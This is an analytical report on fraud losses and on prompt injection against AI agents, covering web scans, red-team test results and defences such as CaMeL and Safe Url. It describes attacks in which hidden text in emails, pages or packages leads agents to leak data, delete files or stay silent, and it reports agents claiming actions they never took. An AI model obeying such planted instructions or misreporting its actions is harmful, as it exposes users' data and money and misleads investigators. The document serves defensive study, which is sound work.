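
Experiments measure how often people and agents fall for deception, but not how much money is lost outside the laboratory. People in the United States report losing tens of billions of dollars a year, according to official statistics. Nobody keeps a comparable public record of losses involving AI agents, so the evidence about them comes from demonstrations, scans of the web and individual incidents.

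### What people lose

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses, 26% more than in 2024. The table lists six crime types that rely wholly or partly on deceiving people. The last column shows the losses from complaints that mentioned AI.

| Crime type | Complaints | Reported losses | Share of losses with a mention of AI |
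|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 23,159 | $0.93 billion | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $0.80 billion | 0.9% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $0.22 billion | 4.8% |

The false supplier email would count as business email compromise, which cost an average of about $123,000 per complaint. Phishing produced the most complaints but only 1% of all losses. That share probably understates phishing's importance, because the FBI gives each complaint a single crime type. If a phishing email leads to a fraudulent bank transfer, the loss is likely to appear under the transfer. The largest losses came from slower frauds such as cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost $7.2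 billion and typically depend on long conversations, fake profits and repeated payments.

According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), people reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025 and about $16 billion to fraud of all kinds. Nearly one in three reports concerned an imposter, though Agostino (2026) notes in *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year* that most of those reports involved no financial loss. The FTC and FBI totals can't be added together because a victim can report the same loss to both agencies. The FTC's database also draws on nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, according to the Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

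Both totals leave out unreported losses. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) cites an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, that the true cost of online crime in 2025 was $148.2 billion. That is about 7.1 times the FBI's figure, so the estimate depends heavily on how many victims the group assumes don't report.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* counts breaches instead of money. It covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between October 2024 and November 2025, using data from almost a hundred contributors such as forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers. Verizon found a "human element", a broader category than deception, in 62% of breaches, and classified 16% mainly as social engineering. Attackers more often got in by exploiting a software vulnerability, the first step in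 31% of cases.

Verizon counts an event as a breach only if someone confirms that data reached an unauthorised party. If a clerk is tricked into changing a supplier's bank details and pays the wrong account, but reveals no data, the company may lose a lot of money without a breach by that definition. The FBI would record the loss and Verizon might not, so even their figures for deceived people measure different things.

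### How much of this involves AI

Of the three organisations, the FBI comes closest to reporting AI-related losses separately. It labelled 22,364 complaints "AI Related", or 2.2% of all complaints. Those complaints account for $893 million in losses, or 4.3% of all losses, and 71% of the $893 million was lost to investment fraud.

The label means only that the complaint mentioned AI. It misses victims who didn't realise software had written the messages, and the FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't know how far AI was involved. It could also include frauds that used AI only as a sales pitch, such as selling shares in an imaginary AI company. Victims are more likely to notice a cloned voice than a well-written email, so the label is probably least reliable for the fluent AI-written text that Heiding and Czybik's teams studied.

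The Consumer Federation of America's $6.3 billion figure for AI-enabled fraud is probably derived from the FBI's $893 million rather than measured separately, since multiplying the FBI's figure by 7.1 gives almost exactly that amount. AI fraud losses are already in the total because the FBI applies its AI label in addition to an ordinary crime type, so beSpacific's summary is wrong to say that AI fraud "added another" $6.3 billion.

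Losses reported to the FBI grew faster before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022 than they have since. They rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $6.9 billion in 2021 and $10.3 billion in 2022, increases of about 64% and 49%. Annual growth since then has been between 21% and 33%. AI may have kept losses rising when they would otherwise have levelled off, but the totals can't show whether it did. The FBI has published figures under its AI label for only one year, so they can't show a trend.

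Verizon reports how attackers use AI but not how much damage they do with it. The typical attacker in its data sought AI help with 15 known techniques, including choosing targets and gaining access. Less than 2.5% of the malware that attackers developed with AI help used rare techniques. These findings fit the view that AI mainly makes familiar attacks easier, although the malware figure does not cover persuasion.

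### What scans of the web have found

Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, and He and colleagues simulated their frauds, so nobody lost real money. In the Chinese tasks that He and colleagues ran, the average simulated loss ranged from ¥53 per task for GPT-5.4 to ¥3,536 for Qwen3-8B, and losses in some single conversations exceeded ¥40,000. Such figures show what might happen if criminals tried the same thing, but not how often they do.

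Scans of public web pages give a closer view of what real attackers do. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight pages in every million. The pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts searched.

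Site operators had placed 80.6% of these texts on their own sites, often in technical headers that visitors never see, and most of the texts were not attempts to steal anything. In a slightly larger collection that added results from two other search services, roughly 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, another 3,000 to identify automated visitors, and about 1,500 to manipulate reputations. The most common template was a request for the model to return random numbers.

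Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked, by giving pages containing them to 13 models in 5,200 trials. When the software supplied the page as plain text, models followed the injected instructions in at most 8% of trials, and smaller models did so most often. When the software preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. The task was to summarise a page, so the results don't show what an agent with access to a bank account would do.

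A search for known phrases finds crude injections much more easily than convincing ones. A believable business email of the kind Radware used against ChatGPT might contain none of the 3,963 phrases. Common Crawl also excludes private email, where an accounts agent would receive most attacks. The scan therefore gives a minimum for one type of injection on public pages, and provides little evidence about the type that OpenAI considers most effective.

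Google's scan of Common Crawl has similar limits. It left social media for a separate study, and most of the apparent injections it found were educational material about prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports that Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove these false alarms. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The starting number is unstated, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. Some pages tried to make an assistant delete all its user's files, but Google thought this unlikely to work and attributed most of what it saw to individuals running experiments or pranks.

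According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at Forcepoint, a security company, agreed that there was no evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But they found the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools. Repeated templates are weak evidence of organised tools, since people also copy pranks from each other. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they found, and many of those were defensive.

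*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) provides some more direct evidence of criminal interest. It reported on 13 August 2026 that criminals were developing injection tools to target AI agents. They presumably expect to make money from these tools, but developing them does not show that they have.

Confirmed damage is harder to count. The Instagram takeovers affected up to about 20,000 people, but if Meta is right about the bug, they shouldn't be counted as cases of a model being misled. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from the agent that targeted an open-source project. A few cases like these aren't enough to estimate the total.

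### Why the totals can't be compared

The FBI has been collecting complaints for 25 years and now receives almost 3,000 a day. Banks, police forces and consumer groups know where to send a victim of fraud. A company whose AI agent has followed a malicious instruction has no equivalent place to report it, and any report it made would probably be recorded under an existing category, without being identified as an attack on an agent.

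Suppose the accounts agent changes the supplier's bank details and the company loses $100,000. The company would probably report business email compromise. If it mentioned the agent, the FBI might add its AI label, which also covers frauds in which a person believed a cloned voice. If the agent leaked customer records instead, Verizon's contributors would have to choose among seven types of action: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. Verizon describes the social type as influencing human behaviour, so they might record a leak by a misled agent as hacking or error.

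Some victims would never report an attack because they wouldn't know about it. A person who has sent money to an impostor usually finds out when the real supplier complains or the relative turns out to be well. But an agent that leaks data may leave no sign its user would notice, and the attacker can instruct it to say nothing about it, as in the EchoLeak email.

An agent's own account of events is also unreliable. The study by He and colleagues counted how often agents claimed to have done something, such as calling the police, without using the tool needed to do it. Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims in the 160 Chinese tasks. An investigator who relied on the conversation could record a payment or a verification that never happened. To count incidents accurately, companies need logs of what the tools did, which is how the study measured losses.

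Loss figures can also leave out most of the harm. The FBI's 2025 total for ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until someone pays, was $32 million. That total normally excludes lost business, staff time and repairs, and some victims report no loss. Clorox says it lost $380 million in one attack, nearly 12 times the FBI's total. If agents mostly leak data or disrupt work, a count of stolen money will miss most of that harm too.

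The largest difference is in exposure, since nearly everyone with a phone or an email address can receive a fraudulent message, while few agents can yet move large sums. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier. But that figure includes people who only paste text into a chatbot, which is very different from letting an agent read incoming mail and make payments. The official figures are also old for this technology. The FBI's cover 2025, and Verizon's stop in November of that year, several months before Meta offered its support assistant worldwide.

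An invented example shows how much exposure matters. Suppose clerks handle 100 million supplier requests a year and agents handle one million. One request in 10,000 is false, clerks accept 5% of the false ones, agents accept 20%, and each one accepted costs $20,000. In the last column, criminals send agents only a tenth as many false requests.

| Invented example | Clerks | Agents, attacked as often | Agents, attacked a tenth as often |
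|---|---|---|---|
| Requests handled | 100 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| False requests | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Successful frauds | 500 | 20 | 2 |
| Total loss | $10 million | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Loss per million requests | $100,000 | $400,000 | $40,000 |

If criminals attack both equally often, clerks lose 25 times as much in total, but the average loss per request is four times as high when an agent handles it. In the last column, agents lose less per request than clerks, although they are still four times as easy to fool. A fair comparison therefore has to account for the number of attempts as well as the losses per request.

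### Two readings of the gap

If recorded losses from misled agents really are small, people may have overstated the danger of prompt injection. Agents may refuse most attacks, and ordinary limits on payments and links may stop most of the rest. Alternatively, criminals may have had little reason to try, because most agents don't yet control enough money or data.

Both explanations predict small losses today, and the FBI's figures by age show why the two are easy to confuse. Complainants under 20 lost an average of about $2,100, compared with $38,500 for those aged 60 and over. Part of the difference comes from the kinds of crime they report, but teenagers also tend to have less money to lose, so their smaller losses don't show that they are better at detecting lies. The FTC similarly notes that when people move their savings to "protect" them after a fake security alert, their losses are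 often limited only by how much money they have.

The two explanations imply different outcomes as agents gain authority. He and colleagues mention programmes from Visa and Mastercard that aim to let agents make payments for users. If prompt injection is overstated, losses per attempt should stay low even for agents that handle large sums, and criminals who try it should give up. If agents have been poor targets, attempts should increase as spending limits rise, and many should succeed.

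The number of similar agents matters as well as their authority. In another invented example, a criminal spends $5,000 developing an injection that works on 5% of the agents that read it. To be profitable on average, each success must bring in more than $100,000 if the injection is used once, but only more than $100 if it is sent to 1,000 agents at no extra cost. Attacks could therefore become profitable quite suddenly, even if agents become no easier to fool.

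The evidence weakly favours the second explanation. Researchers have repeatedly made commercial agents leak data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the attacks don't work. The reported criminal tools also suggest that someone expects agents to become worth attacking. But the researchers chose their targets and had time to refine their methods, and vendors fixed many of the weaknesses they found. A third possibility is that losses are already larger than they appear because companies record them as ordinary fraud or breaches, or miss them altogether.

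To separate these explanations, companies would have to record how many requests agents handled at each level of authority, how many were malicious, how many led to a harmful action, and how much each harmful action cost. They would need the same figures for staff doing the same job. The most useful figure would be the success rate of attacks on agents that can spend substantial sums. A low rate after many serious attempts would suggest that the danger is overstated. Low losses alone would be weak evidence, because there may have been hardly any attempts.

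Card companies could mark payments that an agent started and publish the fraud rate for those payments beside the rate for payments people made themselves. The FBI could split its AI label in two, with one label for complaints about criminals who used AI and another for complaints about AI systems that criminals misled. Neither change would reveal attacks that failed, so companies would also have to record the malicious requests their agents refused.

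## Whether either weakness can be closed

Companies can protect staff and agents by making them harder to fool, or by limiting the damage when they are fooled. Training has done much more for models than for people, but neither is reliable enough to do without other controls.

### Training staff to notice phishing

Many companies send fake phishing emails to their own employees and show anyone who clicks the link a page about how to recognise such messages, on the theory that people learn best just after a mistake. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this approach on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American medical centre, in 2023.

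The medical centre randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups and sent everyone one fake email a month for eight months. In four groups, people who clicked saw a page of advice or an interactive exercise, either of which could be general or tailored to the email they had fallen for. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

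The choice of email made a much bigger difference than training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for one about the vacation policy. On the vacation email, the four trained groups had click rates between 29.9% and 32.0%, and the control group's was 31.0%.

Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked a phishing link at least once. The study's click rates imply that the figure would have been about 65% if all employees had been equally likely to fall for any given email. These figures are close enough to suggest that much of the staff was vulnerable, so retraining a careless minority would not have solved the problem.

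One reason for the small effect is that most employees received hardly any training. Only people who clicked saw the training page, typically about one in ten in a given round, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who opened one without finishing it. This may be because more careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who finished the plain pages of advice did no better than those who abandoned them. The trial therefore shows that a common kind of training achieves little, but it doesn't show that staff can't learn.

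Employees also took a compulsory annual security course, and those who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before. Earlier randomised trials also found little or no benefit from training. In one that Ho and colleagues describe, Lain and others studied 14,000 employees over 15 months, and those who received training clicked more often than those who did not. A trial by Caputo and others found no significant difference. A later, smaller trial by Lain's team found a small benefit, but emails that merely warned staff of the consequences of failing another test worked just as well, so any benefit of training may come mostly from the reminder.

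### Checks that work when people believe the lie

Some protections work even when the victim suspects nothing. A passkey, which replaces a password, is a secret key stored on the user's device and tied to one website's address. To log the user in, the device signs a message from the site, and the browser allows this only at the right address. An employee fooled by a fake login page at another address could type a password into it, but the page can't get anything usable from a passkey.

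Passkeys don't stop a person from making a payment because they believed a false story. An attacker can also ask a help desk to replace a passkey, much as Clorox says a caller got its help desk to reset an employee's multi-factor authentication.

A call-back to the supplier protects payments in a similar way, because it exposes the lie even if the clerk believed the email. The company has to require the call for every change of bank details, because a clerk who has been deceived sees no reason to make it. The call fails if the clerk uses a number from the email, or if an attacker has already changed the one on file.

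Dual approval requires a second employee to release the payment, so the attacker must deceive two people. Suppose each would accept a false request 10% of the time. Both would accept it 1% of the time if they judge it independently, but 10% of the time if the second trusts the first. Dual approval therefore depends more on human judgement than a passkey or a call-back does, although it can work even if the first employee notices nothing.

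Software can enforce checks on the work of both AI agents and clerks. For example, it can hold a change to a supplier's bank details until an employee has telephoned the supplier.

### Making a model harder to fool

David C lists three ways developers try to protect the model itself. They can detect injections before the model acts on them, train the model to rank its instructions, or mark outside text as data.

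Detection usually means a separate program that examines incoming text. A filter that looks for known phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, is easy to avoid because an attacker can reword the order. A language model used as a detector copes better with rewording. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that the attacker then has to deceive both the detector and the agent. This makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

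Developers train a model to rank instructions by giving it examples in which planted text conflicts with what the developer or user wants, and rewarding it for following the developer or user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an automated version in which a model called GPT-Red produces injections and the new model trains against them. The new model also practises legitimate tasks so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

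David C cites Microsoft research showing that marking outside text makes injection harder. But none of these methods gives the model the internal boundary it lacks, so each has to be judged by how often attacks get through. In 2025, researchers defeated most of the published defences they studied through adaptive testing, which means repeatedly revising the attack text to beat a particular defence.

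### Test results from 2026

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives the model's results against automated or professional attackers. The table shows the results with extended reasoning switched on. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
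|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards in the coding and computer tests were probes that look for injections in what the agent reads. The browsing test used auto mode, which adds a check on the agent's actions.

In the coding tests, an attacker with one try would nearly always have failed, but one with 200 tries succeeded in almost a third of the scenarios. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually know less about their target and risk detection each time they try. David C's advice to log failed tool calls is therefore sensible, because the logs may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack.

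Models have improved quickly. In the browsing test without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against the previous model, Opus 4.8, compared with 3.7% against Opus 5. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 reported that when the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers broke through within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The tests may have changed since then, but the later result of one scenario in 14 is only about 7%. No training in the San Diego trial produced an improvement close to this size, and training a model benefits every copy of it.

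The improvement is uneven, however. Claude Mythos 5 was slightly more resistant than Opus 5 in the coding tests, yet 29.7% of attempts succeeded against it in the browsing test without safeguards. A model that resists attacks in one kind of work may not resist them in another.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlights the table's result of zero broken scenarios out of 129. This is an excellent result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, and the attackers had only ten attempts at each scenario. The coding result may also overstate Opus 5's robustness, because the automated attacker had practised on earlier models, not Opus 5.

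Anthropic also compared its models with competitors' on 1,130 attacks from a newer competition, run by the organisers of the one Dziemian and colleagues described. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 with one attempt, and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's own tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. That figure is an average per query, so it doesn't show how often an attacker with many attempts would succeed. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 34% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure would probably be lower, because successes tend to cluster in a few weak scenarios. OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it, so the score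 may not hold for attacks in a different style.

Results from different companies can rank the same models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna. In Anthropic's comparison, attackers succeeded against Luna 43.9% of the time within 15 attempts, a much worse result than Sol's.

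These scores also depend on which attacks the testers thought of. Willison imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files with a particular tool before running the tests. Legitimate packages often include such instructions, but here the tool steals data. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this. Safeguards can also block legitimate actions. In some runs of Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

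### "Send the report to the address in Bob's email"

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that an attacker can fool the model, so they hold that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It develops Willison's earlier proposal to use one model to plan and another to read.

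When a user says, "Send the report to the address in Bob's email," an ordinary agent opens the email, adds its text to the model's input, and lets the model decide what to do next. CaMeL never shows the email to the model that makes the decisions.

The planning model sees only the user's request and a description of the available tools. From these it writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

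```
email   = find_email(sender="Bob")
address = reader("Find the address for the report", email)
report  = find_file("report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

The plan is now fixed. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs it line by line. It fetches Bob's email and passes the text to a second model, the reader, which has no tools and is asked only to return an address. The interpreter stores the result under the name `address`, and the planning model never sees its value.

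The interpreter also labels each value with where it came from and who may receive it. *CaMeL*'s name refers to these labels, which resemble the capabilities Hardy proposed for his compiler because they tie permissions to the data itself. The address's label shows that it came from Bob's email, and the report's label might show that only certain colleagues may read it. Labels stay with values as the program combines them, so a summary of the report would have the same restrictions as the report.

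Before the interpreter sends anything, it runs a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the design, describes a policy as a Python function that the interpreter evaluates when the program calls a tool. For this task, a policy might allow the report to go only to an address the user has typed or to someone who already has permission to read it. If the address in Bob's email meets neither condition, the software can refuse or ask the user, however persuasive the email was.

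The table shows how this would work for four versions of the email.

| What the email contains | Ordinary agent | CaMeL without the policy | CaMeL with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden command to forward other files | May forward them | Doesn't forward them | Doesn't forward them |
| A hidden command to give the attacker's address | May send the report to the attacker | May send the report to the attacker | Refuses or asks the user |
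| A false address in a believable message | Probably sends the report to the attacker | Probably sends the report to the attacker | Refuses or asks the user |
| Bob's real new address | Sends the report to Bob | Sends the report to Bob | Refuses or asks the user |

CaMeL works best against the command to forward other files. The reader has no tool for forwarding them, and the plan contains no such step, so the command fails even if the reader tries to follow it. The attacker can still change the address, because the user asked the assistant to take it from the email.

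The policy treats the false address and Bob's real new address the same. The labels record that both came from Bob's email, but not whether either address is correct. If an attacker has broken into Bob's mailbox, even the sender's name is correct. Someone has to telephone Bob to check, as the clerk would telephone the supplier. If the software asks the user instead and she approves without checking, the attacker gets the report.

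### What CaMeL costs

Fixing the plan in advance makes some tasks harder. An ordinary agent can look at what a tool returns and work out how to use it, but CaMeL's planner has to write its program before it sees any results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which adapts the design to groups of agents, found that the agents needed full descriptions of each tool's output format to work reasonably well. The paper considers writing these descriptions a modest job that developers need to do only once for a given set of tools. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents a rival defence, tested CaMeL and found it significantly slower than defences that only add a prompt or a filter, partly because CaMeL has to write whole programs.

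A more serious drawback appears when the right action depends on what the agent reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant would lose little, because outside text should rarely determine which actions it takes or in what order. This is true of the request about Bob, but less so of the accounts agent, which an employee has asked to deal with the morning's mail. Until the agent has read the mail, nobody knows whether it needs to pay an invoice, correct an address or answer a complaint.

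A planner can handle some of this by allowing only a few fixed outcomes. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, an assistant must find this month's invoices among a user's files and send them to the accounts department. A separate reader examines each file and can return only yes or no. A malicious file can make its own reader return yes, but the attacker could have got the same result with a file that looked like an invoice. The malicious file can't affect the other files or cause anything to be sent to a new address.

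The accounts agent could likewise sort messages into fixed categories, each with a safe procedure. A request to change bank details, for instance, could always lead to a telephone call. The more varied the mail, the more categories the developer needs, and the closer the system comes to conventional software that uses a model only to sort messages.

Restricting the reader's answers helps less when the attacker wants to influence the answer itself. In David C's recruitment example, using a separate reader for each CV would prevent hidden text in one from changing another candidate's score. But the applicant only wants to raise his own score, and a reader that can only answer with a number from one to ten can still give him a ten.

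### Safe Url and the privilege-drop rule

CaMeL reorganises the whole agent, but a company can also add checks to an existing one. OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a standard method in software security. A source is anything an attacker can use to influence the system, such as an email or web page. A sink is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as following a link or sending a message. An attack needs both, so developers look for routes from a source to a sink and put a check on each.

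OpenAI's Safe Url check looks for cases where the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way to do the task. The same check covers searches and page visits in Deep Research and in OpenAI's Atlas browser. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, so Safe Url mainly protects against those the model doesn't refuse.

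Safe Url helps less against an attack that changes something inside the company. If the accounts agent replaces a supplier's account number with the attacker's, no secret has to leave the company, and the money is lost later through an ordinary payment. That kind of attack needs its own check, such as a call-back. Fixed rules can also have gaps. Ayush Paul exploited one in Anthropic's rule about web addresses by getting Claude to spell out a user's name through the links it followed.

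David C recommends a broader rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If a supplier can't edit a company's records, an agent that has read the supplier's email shouldn't be able to either, though it could still draft a change for an employee to check.

If the agent reads text from several people, a strict version of the rule would leave it only the permissions they all share. Writing P(x) for the set of things that x may do, an agent that works for user U and has read text from A and B could do only

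P(U) ∩ P(A) ∩ P(B)

where ∩ means "what the sets have in common". One email from a complete stranger could therefore leave the agent able to do almost nothing for the rest of the task. CaMeL avoids much of this problem by applying the restriction to the reader, while the planner, which has read nothing from the stranger, keeps its tools.

The privilege-drop rule would have prevented the Instagram takeovers more simply. The attackers had no right to add an email address to someone else's account, so an assistant acting on their messages could not have added one either. But the rule depends on knowing who wrote the text, and a message an attacker sent from Bob's hijacked mailbox would get Bob's privileges.

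### Whether CaMeL fixes injection

David C and OpenAI disagree about the cause of injection, but both recommend limiting the harm a misled model can do. The diagnosis still matters when developers choose controls. OpenAI advises them to use the controls a human worker would need in a similar position. This would lead them to refund limits and call-backs, but probably not to CaMeL. An employer can't guarantee that a letter won't affect what the clerk who reads it decides to do next. Software can provide that guarantee by using two models, as CaMeL does, and this is useful because a model may follow commands that a clerk would ignore. Besides the comparison with staff, OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, which comes from conventional software security.

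CaMeL guarantees something about the system around the model, much as a parameterised query does for a database. It fixes the plan before the email arrives, just as the query fixes the command before the surname arrives. Neither checks whether the surname or the address is true. CaMeL also doesn't refute David C's argument that models are inherently confusable, because its reader can still obey hidden text.

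The comparison isn't exact, because a database can store a surname without interpreting it, whereas CaMeL's reader has to interpret the email. Hidden text could make the reader return the attacker's address when a person looking at the same message would see only Bob's. CaMeL therefore limits what the flaw can affect but doesn't remove it, and some of the remaining errors would be ones no clerk would make.

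CaMeL moves the boundary outside the model, which is only a weak objection to it. Telephone engineers protected their switches similarly, by moving commands to a separate channel. For a task such as sending Bob the report, a company can rely on the plan staying fixed without having to measure how many attacks fail.

The guarantee is narrower than the one telephone engineers achieved, because it covers only tasks that someone can plan before reading the untrusted text. Companies often want agents that read whatever arrives and then decide what to do about it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they and their defences depend on the current kind of language model.
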